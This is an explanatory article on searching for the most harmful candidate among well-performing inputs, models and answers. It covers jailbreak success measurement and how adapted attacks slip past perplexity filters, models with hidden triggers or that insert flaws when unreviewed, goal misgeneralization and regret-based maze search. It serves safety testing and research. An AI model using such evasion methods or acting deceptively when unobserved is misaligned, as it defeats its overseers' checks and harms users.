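# Searching for the worst case among inputs and solutions that perform well

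## What does it mean to search for the worst case among good performers?

In a search for the worst case among good performers, a tester uses two separate measures, one for how well a candidate performs and one for how much harm it does. The tester looks for the most harmful candidate among those that meet a performance standard. A candidate may be a plan for a power grid, a statistical model, a computer program or an AI system's reply. Researchers in mathematical optimisation have studied sets of nearly optimal solutions since the 1970s. People who work on AI safety (how to keep AI systems from doing serious damage) now face a problem with the same structure, because many different behaviours can get the same good score and some of them are dangerous.

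The search ignores poor performers because people notice them before they do much damage. If a program crashes on its first run, its owner deletes it, but a program that passes every test goes into service even if it also leaves a way in for attackers.

### Five candidates

Suppose a buyer has five candidates, each with a performance score out of 100 and a harm score out of 10.

| Candidate | Performance | Harm |
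|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 1 |
| B | 94 | 6 |
| C | 93 | 2 |
| D | 60 | 9 |
| E | 20 | 10 |

The buyer sets the standard at 90, so A, B and C pass.

Without screening for performance, the harm could reach 10, the figure for E. This is the unconstrained worst case, and it is the right number for an organisation that deploys whatever it receives. The average harm among the three candidates that pass is (1 + 6 + 2) / 3 = 3, which is what to expect over many random picks among them. The greatest harm among the three is 6, for B. This is the constrained worst case, the most harm possible when the screening works but somebody else chooses among the candidates that pass.

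Which number matters depends on how the choice is made. A buyer who always takes the top scorer gets A, with a harm of 1, and may conclude that good performers are harmless. Suppose instead that a contractor chooses, and gains from whatever the harm measure records. The contractor can't use D or E, because the buyer would reject them. The contractor would pick B, which passes with one point less than the best score and does twice the average harm. A buyer who expected a harm of 3 calculated the average correctly, but the average describes a different way of choosing. The contractor doesn't have to be malicious, since a preference for cheap materials would have the same effect if cheapness and harm go together. An AI system that picks one of many passing answers, with aims that differ from its user's, is in the same position as the contractor.

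### The formula

Write x for a candidate, P(x) for its performance and D(x) for the damage it does. Let P* be the best known performance, and let ε (epsilon), the tolerance, be how far below P* a candidate may fall and still count as good. The problem is then:

maximise D(x) over all x with P(x) ≥ P* − ε

In the example, P* is 95 and ε is 5. The candidates that satisfy the condition make up the good region, and the one with the highest D in that region is the constrained worst case. Increasing ε never lowers the highest D, because it can add candidates to the region but can't remove any.

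A small ε can matter a great deal. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a triangle before turning to electricity networks. The triangle has corners at (1, 100), (100, 1) and (100, 100), and the goal is to find the point farthest to the right. Every point on the right-hand edge is optimal, but the second coordinate ranges from 1 to 100 along it. If the second coordinate measures another concern, the best and worst values for that concern both occur among the exact optima, and a solver that optimizes only the first coordinate chooses among them arbitrarily.

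If the top right corner then moves one unit left, to (99, 100), the only remaining winner is the point (100, 1), where the second value is 1. A tester who accepts 1% less on the first coordinate can reach (99, 100), where the second value is a hundred times larger. Viens and colleagues treat the second value as a benefit. If it is a harm, a tester who looks only at the optimum misses nearly all of it.

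The electricity example is a network with only three connection points, but even there, different plans tie for the lowest cost. The solver met the demand by running one generator and leaving a second switched off, although the second could have met it at the same cost. The solver's plan is unworkable in a more realistic model of alternating current, which the cost calculation left out. Larger networks have many more ties, because every alternative in one part can combine with every alternative in another.

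### Situations, answers and models

The formula leaves open what x is, and in work on AI it can be any of three things.

The worst case can be a situation that the system faces, such as a road junction that a competent driver clears safely but where a self-driving car under test hits a cyclist. P is the score a competent driver could reach at that junction, and D is the damage the tested car does there. The condition on P excludes junctions where any driver would crash, because we would learn little about the tested car from them.

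The worst case can be an answer that the system gives. For example, hundreds of different functions might pass a programmer's tests, but one of them might also contain a flaw that an attacker could later exploit. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists coding and research advice as such tasks because they have many correct solutions, and a misaligned AI (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) could choose one that is correct but harmful.

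x can also be a whole trained model. A bank might train two equally accurate credit-scoring models, one of which relies heavily on the applicant's postcode. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures how much such reliance can vary. It considers all the models in a chosen class that perform within ε of a reference model, and finds the most and the least that any of them relies on a given variable. If the highest value is low, no good model in the class relies much on the variable, and if the lowest value is high, they all do. When relying on the variable is harmful, the highest value is the constrained worst case.

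### Acceptable always, good on average

AI safety researchers made a version of this separation before they wrote it as a constrained search. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, starts from a system that performs well on its training data but behaves terribly on some input once in use. He borrows a notion of "acceptable" behaviour from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who mentored the work. The notion must meet two conditions. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high average reward, its developers can be content. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour on every input must not make a hard training problem much harder.

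The standard for acceptability is low but must be met every time, unlike the higher standard for reward, which only has to be met on average. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. Deceiving the user is unacceptable if the standard includes honesty, as Hubinger suggests it could.

Both conditions fit the formula if x is a trained model and D(x) is the worst thing that model does on any input. The second condition then means that the good region contains at least one model with a D of about zero. This concerns only the least harmful good performer and can be true even when the most harmful one is dreadful, so training has to find one of the models with a D of about zero.

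An alternative is to add acceptability to the reward and train on the sum. Hubinger expects any safe system to do some of this, but he thinks the guarantee it gives is weak. It applies to the average, and it no longer holds when the inputs the model meets in use differ from those in training. A model that plans internally may also end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded, or may learn to look well-behaved until training stops.

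His simplest case shows how little a good average can guarantee, even when conditions are the same in training and use. Suppose a model misbehaves at random with a fixed but unknown probability per step, every probability is equally likely beforehand, and the model has completed N training steps without misbehaving. The chance of at least one bad act in the next M steps is then M / (N + M + 1). After a million clean steps, the risk is about 1% over ten thousand steps of use and about 50% over a million. The clean record is therefore reassuring only when use is much shorter than training, and people rarely want to use a model so briefly.

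A model that misbehaves only under specific conditions is harder still to test. Hubinger repeats an example of Christiano's in which a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. Proposed factors are easy to check but too hard to find for an adversary in training to produce the trigger, though somebody may publish them one day. A more ordinary trigger would be a date. Christiano proposed, and Hubinger develops, a remedy that lets the adversary describe a situation ("an input that contains the factors") without having to construct it. Hubinger would then weigh two estimates: how likely the described situation is to arise, and how likely the model is to misbehave if it does. The second estimate is the hard part, because it may not be possible to make it reliably for inputs nobody can write down.

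### How far to take worst-case thinking

People disagree about whether the worst case deserves this much attention. Much of the disagreement is about who or what is choosing, and how much harm one bad choice can do.

The reason to search for the worst case is clearest when something is pushing a system towards failure. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a companion agenda, argues that average behaviour gives little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. Even one failure could be unacceptable in medicine or law, it adds, or in automated AI research, where an error might let a model escape by copying itself elsewhere. The problem may also persist as systems improve. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, noted that superhuman game-playing systems were still highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, and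 suggested that worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind average ability. This was a conjecture based on the evidence available in 2023, and the superhuman examples came from games, which are a narrow domain.

However, a pure worst-case standard can be impossible to meet, or can be met by a useless system, such as one that refuses every request and so does no harm by its answers. The performance condition in the formula excludes that system, which never enters the good region, but it doesn't solve the problems with training bad cases away. UK AISI's agenda cites findings that adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them, can generalise poorly and damage ordinary ability.

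Christiano himself has given the most careful account of when good average performance is enough. In *low stakes alignment* (2021) he calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that developers can watch what happens, collect data and retrain before the damage adds up. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, k the delay before retraining takes effect, and T the number of decisions. His goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned model, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, this bound grows only tenfold, so the allowed loss per decision shrinks. He can point to a proof only for convex training problems, and he argues by analogy for neural networks. If one decision can cause a catastrophe, ρ is enormous and the bound is too loose to be useful, so he treats catastrophes as a separate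 problem that still has to be solved.

However, Christiano's argument assumes that the retraining uses an objective that accounts for the harm. Suppose the five candidates are behaviours and the developers retrain on performance alone. Retraining then favours A over B by only one point out of a hundred, and between B and C it favours the more harmful one. A selector that picks B a thousand times does 6,000 units of harm where a lottery would have done about 3,000, and no single choice looks alarming. Christiano allows for something like this when he warns that a world of small decisions can still deteriorate in a thousand small ways, each too obscure for people to understand.

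Still, the selector's worst case isn't always the right number to use. A training process with no tendency towards harm is closer to the lottery, and planning for B every time would be overcautious. But a high performance score doesn't show that training is like the lottery, so that claim needs a separate argument.

### Text as a search space

In the triangle, the worst case is easy to find because it must lie at one of the few corners of the good region. Viens and colleagues note that when the model and the second concern are both linear, ranking a finite list of such points is guaranteed to find the worst case. This method is not available when the search is over language.

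A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or roughly 10^94, possible sequences of 20 tokens (about one sentence). A tester who had checked a billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27. Most sequences are gibberish, and a performance standard would exclude them, but even if only one in 10^60 made sense, 10^34 would remain, which is still too many to check.

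A space of tokens is hard to search because it is discrete as well as large. In the triangle, moving a point slightly changes its harm only slightly. But swapping one token can turn a safe instruction into a dangerous one, so a low harm score for one sentence is weak evidence about a sentence that differs by one word.

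## How should "good performance" be defined for such a search?

The constrained worst case depends on where the tester sets the performance standard. The buyer's five candidates show how much:

| Standard | Candidates that pass | Constrained worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 94.5 | A | A, harm 1 |
| 90 | A, B, C | B, harm 6 |
| 55 | A, B, C, D | D, harm 9 |

The candidates are the same in every row. Lowering the standard by half a point, from 94.5 to 94, multiplies the harm by six because it lets B in. Lowering it further changes nothing until it reaches 60, where D gets in. Reporting the harm at several standards is therefore more informative than reporting it at one. A result that holds across a range of thirty points deserves more trust than one that depends on half a point.

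### Absolute and relative standards

The formula uses a relative standard, P* − ε, which moves with the best known performance, whereas an absolute standard stays at 90. With A's 95 as the best score and ε at 5, both standards are 90, but they differ if the best score changes.

Suppose someone submits a sixth candidate with a performance of 99.5 and no harm. The relative standard rises to 94.5, B drops out, and the worst case falls from 6 to 1. This is correct if the buyer compares submissions and considers only those close to the best. But if the buyer accepts anything above 90, the contractor can still deliver B, so the worst case has not improved. The opposite error occurs when all the known candidates are weak. If D and E were the only ones, P* would be 60, the standard would be 55, and D would count as good even though the buyer would never accept it.

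The standard for good performance should match how solutions are actually chosen. It should be absolute if they only have to reach a pass mark, and relative if they compete with each other. Training that keeps pushing a model's score upwards is closer to a competition.

The same reasoning applies to ε, which should be the amount of performance a candidate can lose before the person choosing notices or objects. Measurement error sets a minimum for ε. If a test has 100 independent tasks and a candidate's true success rate is 94%, the standard error of its score is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 100), or about 2.4 points. Such a test can't reliably separate A, B and C, and luck would largely determine which of them met a standard of 94.5.

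Noise also lets bad candidates in. A candidate with a true success rate of 85% will score 90 or more on this test about one time in ten. Among fifty such candidates, around five will pass by luck, and the search will then pick the most harmful of them. A tester can remove most of the lucky ones by measuring the winner again on fresh tasks, but it is less clear that the tester should. If the buyer's real inspection is a single run of the same 100 tasks, lucky candidates will go into service, so they belong in the good region.

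### Whose performance counts

In the contractor example, performance and harm are both measured on the same product. This doesn't work when the search is over situations. If a tester keeps only the road junctions where the tested car scores well, and hitting a cyclist lowers the car's score, the search excludes the failures it was meant to find. The score has to come from a reference solver, such as the competent driver in the junction example. One way to define the region is by regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the tested system's score.

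For misuse, good performance depends on the quality of the harmful output, because the person asking wants an output that works. A model that agrees to help a fraudster and then writes nonsense has failed to refuse, but it has done little harm. Tests of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse) have often counted any answer as a success, regardless of quality.

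### How far ignoring quality overstates harm

Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, complained that most jailbreak papers claimed high success rates, often close to 100%, and suspected that most of these claims were exaggerated. They also found that jailbreaks tended to make the model less capable.

A year later, *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss. Harmful answers are hard to grade because the grader needs expertise and nobody knows how well the model would have answered without its safeguards. Nikolić and colleagues therefore used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems and some harder competition problems, all with known answers. They made models refuse these topics, either by instructing them to or by training them further on examples of refusals.

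They also reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of these without any extra training. The odd wording alone might have made the problems harder, so they wrote a matching set about unicorns and potions and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form. Then they applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers.

They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

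tax = (U₀ − U₁) / U₀

U₀ is the original model's accuracy, and U₁ is its accuracy after the jailbreak on the questions it answers. Because U₁ excludes refusals, the tax measures how good the answers are, not how often the jailbreak works.

The largest tax was 92%, on maths. LLaMA 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, normally solved 93.9% of the school problems, so a tax of that size would leave it solving about 7.5%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. With Claude, some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. How often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict its tax, and harder maths did not consistently raise the tax. A tester who counts every answer as a full success would overstate the value of the answers by about a third at a tax of 26%, and by a factor of about twelve at 92%.

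The method of judging success can matter as much as the jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight families of jailbreak on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. Their loosest check counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Their most demanding check had a language model rate how specific (s) and how convincing (c) each answer was, from 1 to 5. The published formula combines the ratings as (s + c − 2) / 8, with zero for a refusal. A success needed a score above 0.5, so an answer rated 3 on both, which scores exactly 0.5, failed.

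One family's success rate was 96.0% by the phrase check but 2.7% by the judge, which moved it from first place to last. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of its answers from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request in English. The checks can't be ranked from lenient to strict, however. A different family's success rate was zero by a trained classifier but 37.3% by the judge, so the two may be measuring different things. These figures are only descriptive, because nobody had independently validated the judge and the experiment was run once.

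Their paper also calculates how a small error rate grows when a search makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of useless answers and a jailbreak gets fifty independent tries at each request. Even if every answer were useless, the chance of at least one false success per request would be 1 − 0.99^50, so the tester would report success on about 39.5% of requests.

These results show that testers who ignore quality can greatly overstate harm, but not that jailbroken models are mostly harmless. Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about the same for larger and smaller models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that for newer models the tax shrinks as capability grows. Zhu and Wang's team, who work at Anthropic, tested the company's own models with 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost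 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. The researchers tried ten ways of wording each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

Jailbreaks still reduce performance in some cases. Across the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needs the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needs the least. A preliminary test on a task with many steps showed a loss of 40%. But an average over 28 jailbreaks estimates the loss for an attacker who picks one at random, and a real attacker would pick a good one. The strongest jailbreak in the set reduced Opus 4.6's performance by about 2%.

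Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy). Their evidence is limited because it comes from one family of models, uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and covers 28 jailbreaks, most of which don't get past Anthropic's current filters. Still, it is enough to rule out assuming the same performance loss as in older models. A tester who wants a quality condition has to measure quality for the model and task in question.

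### Limits on what counts as a plausible input

A tester can also restrict the search to inputs that look like ordinary text. This adds a second condition to the formula:

maximise D(x) over all x with P(x) ≥ P* − ε and S(x) ≤ γ

S(x) measures how strange the input is, and γ (gamma) is the greatest strangeness allowed. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when tokens are hard to predict from the ones before them.

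*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) built a simple version by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text. The counts give an estimated probability p for each token given the one before it. A stretch of eight tokens has seven such probabilities, and its perplexity is (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7). If every token had a one-in-a-hundred chance of following the last, the perplexity would be 100. Boreiko and colleagues rejected any input containing a stretch with a perplexity above 38,276, chosen because 99.9% of natural text passes that limit. The limit is loose, and because it depends only on neighbouring pairs, a text can pass without making sense.

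They then tried five kinds of jailbreak on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. The percentages are average success rates:

| Jailbreak | No limit | Limit added, jailbreak unchanged | Jailbreak adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | close to zero | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | close to zero | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | little change | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | little change | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | little change | 10% |

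PRS still leads by a wide margin when the search takes the limit into account from the start. The middle column only shows how many jailbreaks found without the limit also meet it. This makes the methods designed to write fluently look like the main danger, because PRS and GCG normally produce text that looks like gibberish, which the limit removes. Estimating the constrained worst case therefore requires searching within the limit, as in the last column.

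The strictness of the limit matters, just as ε does for performance. In a smaller run on Llama 2 7B, PRS succeeded about 62% of the time under the loose limit. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the limit so that only 95% of natural text passed, PRS struggled to exceed 25%. However, the tighter limit also blocks more ordinary users.

Even the loose limit's rejection rate varies widely by language. It rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in English, but after translation it rejected 29.0% in German, 68.7% in Finnish and none in Chinese. A tester who searched only within the limit would miss much of what a Finnish speaker might type, along with any harm it led to.

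### When is a test case too adversarial?

Sometimes the tester wants to know what a model tends to do by itself, not what a clever input can force it to do. UK AISI's agenda on reinforcement learning describes why this is difficult. Suppose a model takes a bad action that might have resulted from a misunderstanding. The tester could run many variations of the case, and if the model still takes the action when no misunderstanding is possible, the innocent explanation becomes less likely. But a tester who keeps changing the case until something bad happens may just have jailbroken the model, which is weak evidence about what it would have done otherwise.

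UK AISI asks how to quantify the degree of adversariality, and which properties of a test would distinguish "pervasive, coherent and directed misbehaviour" from arbitrary jailbreaks. It says it knows of no prior work on this.

The same problem affects the search for bad contexts, meaning inputs on which a model misbehaves although it behaves well on related ones. For example, a model might write clean code when it expects a review and insert a flaw when it doesn't. With enough optimisation of the input, a tester can probably get any current language model to output almost anything. So if a model counted as safe only when it had no bad contexts, every current model would probably fail, and the standard couldn't distinguish a model with harmful aims from one that is merely easy to trick.

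A tester might instead look at the output, ignoring a single bad sentence but counting sustained misbehaviour, in which each bad step leads to the next. This helps with trivial cases, but a strong jailbreak could set off such a chain in a model that would never have started one by itself, so the tester can't rely on the output alone.

The search could also be restricted to plausible inputs, with plausibility measured by perplexity. The results for PRS suggest that this won't be enough. The adapted version still worked 82% of the time within a perplexity limit that nearly all natural text meets, and those successes aren't good evidence about the models' own aims. It might be better to search only for inputs that the model itself would recognise as occasions to misbehave, but a model may not have a stored list of these and may only work out what to do when it is in the situation.

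A test can be adversarial even when its inputs are ordinary. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests in plain words. With one answer per request, none of their checks recorded a success. With 100 answers per request, the judge found at least one success for half of the requests, while an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. No perplexity limit would catch this, because the same plain requests were simply repeated. Whether these successes should count depends on whether anybody will send the same request 100 times.

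### Do limits hide danger?

The main objection to limits of this kind is that real attackers don't respect them. If a tester excludes gibberish but the deployed system accepts it, the reported worst case is too low. A tester who applied the perplexity limit to the original PRS would report almost no danger, while an attacker using it against an unfiltered system would succeed 89% of the time.

I think this rules out limits that exist only in the test, but some limits also exist outside it. Whatever selects the input determines the right limit.

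If ordinary users choose the input, a plausibility limit is reasonable, provided that it covers everyone who will use the system, including people who write in Finnish. If an attacker chooses the input, the tester should keep only the limits that bind the attacker. A perplexity filter is one such limit if the deployed system runs one, and the search should then adapt to it. Another is the number of attempts an attacker can make. Output quality also counts, because attackers have their own reasons to discard useless answers.

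If the AI itself does the selecting, the limit that matters is what its overseers would notice and reject. The strangeness of an input offers little protection in this case. A perplexity limit might well exclude the factors of RSA-2048, the trigger in Christiano's example, but another AI system or an accomplice could supply them on purpose.

Often nobody knows in advance which of these will apply. As with ε, loosening a limit can never lower the worst case, so the looser limit is the cautious choice, but the worst case it gives may never happen. A buyer who doubts that the inspectors will enforce the limit of 90 can also try 55, and will then find D, with a harm of 9. How much weight to give D depends on how often the inspectors let a 60 through.

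## How can a tester find damaging situations that a competent system would handle?

Looking for the situation in which an AI system scores lowest is a flawed way to find the worst situation for it, as an example with three mazes shows. An agent (a program that acts step by step) gets a score from 0 to 1, which is higher the faster it reaches the exit.

| Maze | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
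|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A search for the lowest score returns the unsolvable maze, where walls surround the exit. The tester learns nothing about the agent's flaws from it, because any agent would fail. The search also stays there, because no maze can score lower. Regret, the gap between the two scores in the table, is 0 in the unsolvable maze and highest in the hard one, where the agent scored 0.7 less than it could have.

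When scores can't be negative, regret can't exceed the best achievable score, so a regret of 0.7 guarantees that a score of at least 0.7 was possible. Searching for high regret therefore enforces the performance condition, but only partly. If the best achievable score in a fourth maze is 0.5 and the agent gets 0, the regret is 0.5, but a tester who only wants mazes with a best score of 0.9 or more would exclude the maze.

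Regret also reflects only what the score measures. If the agent reaches the exit on time but knocks over a lamp, and the score ignores the damage, regret is zero. A tester who cares about such damage needs a separate measure of harm, and should search for the most harmful outcome among mazes that a reference solver can finish quickly without breaking anything.

The problem with low scores also arises outside mazes. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes earlier tools that looked for network conditions in which a controller scored as low as possible. These tools often found outages in which no controller could have succeeded.

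### PAIRED, prioritized level replay and ACCEL

Most regret-based search comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers wanted to train agents on mazes that were hard but solvable, so they wrote programs that keep selecting mazes where the current agent has high regret. A tester can run the same programs on a finished agent without the training step.

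Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED in 2020. It has a generator, the agent in training and a second agent that serves as the reference. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator designs a maze.
2. Both agents attempt it.
3. The program subtracts the first agent's score from the second agent's, and uses the difference as its estimate of regret.
4. The generator learns to design mazes with a larger difference, while the agents learn to score higher.

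If the second agent scores 0.8 in the hard maze, the estimate is 0.5 instead of the true 0.7. Both agents score 0 in the unsolvable maze, so the generator gets no reward for designing it. PAIRED keeps no list of mazes, and only the generator retains information from earlier rounds.

PAIRED guarantees, given some conditions on the reward, that the agent can solve every solvable maze if the agent and the generator reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that training may never reach an equilibrium and probably won't when both sides are neural networks. They replaced the generator with a set of probabilities over a fixed list of mazes, added a bonus for spreading the probabilities out, and proved that this version converges to an approximate,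 local equilibrium. The version they tested relaxed some of the proof's assumptions to improve performance, and it outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments.

Prioritized level replay, which Minqi Jiang and colleagues developed in 2021, generates mazes at random instead of with a learned generator. In some rounds, it makes a new batch, runs the agent on it, estimates the regret in each maze and keeps the mazes with the highest estimates in a store of fixed size. In other rounds, it trains the agent on mazes from the store and updates their estimates. In the robust version, the agent learns only from stored mazes. As the agent masters a maze, the agent's regret in it falls, and another maze replaces it in the store.

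This method can keep only the mazes that the random program makes. ACCEL, which Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues published in 2022, also edits stored mazes. After training the agent on some of them, it makes small random edits, such as removing a wall or moving the starting point, and estimates the agent's regret in the edited copies. It stores the copies with high estimates and can edit them again. A chain of small edits can therefore produce a maze that random sampling would almost never produce, provided the permitted edits can reach it.

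If the agent is already trained, prioritized level replay amounts to sampling mazes at random and keeping the worst ones, while ACCEL searches by editing the worst mazes found so far.

### Estimating the best achievable score

True regret usually can't be computed because, as Monette and colleagues note, it requires an optimal agent for every situation. In small mazes it can be, because a program can find the shortest path. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, also computed it for mazes where the agent collects keys to open chests. They did this by checking 21,600 possible orders of collection in each maze. But a streaming service that picks one of six quality levels for each of 48 pieces of video has 6^48 options, or about 10^37, which is too many to check one by one.

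A common substitute for the best achievable score is the highest score the agent has ever had in that maze. The program subtracts the agent's recent average from it to estimate the gap. Suppose the agent's best run in the hard maze scored 0.35 and its average there is 0.3. The estimated gap is 0.05, far below the true gap of 0.7. In the easy maze, its best run scored 1.0 and its average is 0.9, so the estimated gap is 0.1. The program would rank the easy maze above the hard one because the agent has never come close to the best achievable score in the hard maze.

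*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) finds this fault in a widely used estimate called MaxMC. MaxMC takes the agent's best score in the maze, subtracts the score the agent predicts for itself at each step, and averages the differences. It needs at least one good run, which is least likely in the hardest mazes.

The other common estimate, positive value loss (PVL), uses only the agent's predictions and rewards. Suppose the agent predicts a score of 0.5 at the start, 0.8 when it sees the exit, and 0.1 after a wrong turn. The changes are +0.3 and −0.7. In its simplest form, PVL replaces negative changes with zero and then averages, so it counts the increase and ignores the drop, even though hard mazes mostly produce drops.

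Mead and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the drop. If the agent's predictions are correct and nothing in the maze is random, an agent that repeats the same first steps can reach the point where the expected score was 0.8. The best achievable score is therefore at least 0.8, and since the agent expected 0.5 at the start, its regret is at least 0.3. The practical version, called maximised negative advantage (MNA), compares the highest expectation with what the agent expects or has earned a few steps later, which here gives 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. It averages this difference over different numbers of steps and over the whole run.

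MNA's weakness is that an agent's predictions can be wrong. An agent that sees the exit through a gap may expect 0.8 even if no path leads there, and the unsolvable maze would then get a high estimate. Mead and colleagues therefore set the estimate to zero for any maze the agent has never solved.

This penalty is a sensible precaution in training, but it can hide the mazes a tester is looking for. If a maze has a best score of 1.0 and the agent always fails, the regret is 1.0, the highest possible, and the penalty removes the maze along with the unsolvable ones. An agent that solves a maze 5% of the time still has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of failing ten attempts in a row. A tester with a separate reference solver doesn't need the penalty, because one success by the reference proves that the maze is solvable.

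Mead and colleagues compared the estimates by training agents with each one and testing them on handmade puzzles. In the key mazes, the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door, which few of the random training mazes required. In Sokoban, it had to push boxes onto marked squares. These are the average shares of test puzzles solved:

| Method | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Random training puzzles | 52% | 0% |
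| Prioritized level replay with PVL | 3% | 13% |
| Prioritized level replay with MaxMC | 29% | 36% |
| Prioritized level replay with MNA | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 90% | 21% |

Prioritized level replay with either of the older estimates did worse than random training in the key mazes, so a poor estimate can be worse than no search. PAIRED also did very badly in these mazes. Its two agents trained on the same mazes and neither had learned to use keys, so both failed and the difference between them was small.

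In Sokoban, however, MNA only matched MaxMC under prioritized level replay and did much worse under ACCEL. Most random Sokoban puzzles are impossible, and Mead and colleagues suggest that many of the solvable ones are already difficult, so it would matter less whether an estimate picks out the hard ones.

The size of the space also mattered. When the training mazes grew from 13 by 13 squares to 21 by 21, the share of key mazes solved with MNA fell from 84% to 43% for prioritized level replay and from 90% to 31% for ACCEL. A learned generator that fills in the maze as the agent explores it still reached 80%, though it took about four times as long to run.

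All these figures measure how well agents learned, which is indirect evidence of how well an estimate finds failures. The best puzzle for teaching may not be the one with the highest regret. Another score, learnability, is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so it is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. If a solved maze scores 1 and a failed one 0, a solvable maze with p = 0.05 has a regret of 0.95 and a learnability of 0.0475, while a maze with p = 0.5 has a regret of 0.5 and a learnability of 0.25. A tester who wants the worst case needs the first maze, though a teacher may well prefer the second.

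### Finding an agent that learned the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether searching for high regret could expose a hidden fault called goal misgeneralization. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. It might learn to go to the cheese or to go to the corner, and either goal would earn the same score in most training mazes. If the cheese is later moved, a mouse that learned to go to the corner will still run there skilfully and find no cheese.

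The two goals can be hard to tell apart by average score. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes and scores run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the two goals require different behaviour in a share α of the training mazes, and α is no larger than the tolerance ε, then the good region contains an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly.

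The second proof concerns agents trained to make their largest regret as small as possible. Such an agent's regret in use can't exceed its largest regret over all mixtures of mazes. That largest regret can in principle be zero, because an agent that sees the whole maze could act perfectly in each one. An agent whose largest regret is at most ε therefore scores within ε of the best possible score in use, however common the unusual mazes become. But the proof assumes a search that always finds the mixture with the highest regret, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the search falls short.

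They then ran the experiment in three environments:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the wrong goal was to reach the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, cheese and dish were usually in the same place, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, only opening chests earned a reward. Ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was useful. Unusual mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that valued keys for themselves would waste time on them.

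The experiments varied the share of unusual mazes from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% as comparisons. Agents were trained in three ways: on random mazes, with prioritized level replay, and with ACCEL. The last two are search methods, and each ran once with regret estimated from the agent's own record and once with the best achievable score computed exactly. The final test used 256 unusual mazes.

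Agents trained on random mazes pursued the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were unusual. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that pursued the wrong goal still did well in ordinary mazes, and in unusual ones they did well at the wrong goal, so they hadn't simply failed to learn.

The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer unusual mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced agents with the right goal when 1% of the mazes were unusual. ACCEL with exact best scores was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of unusual mazes, including one in 100,000. The searches generally did this by selecting unusual mazes much more often than the random program generated them.

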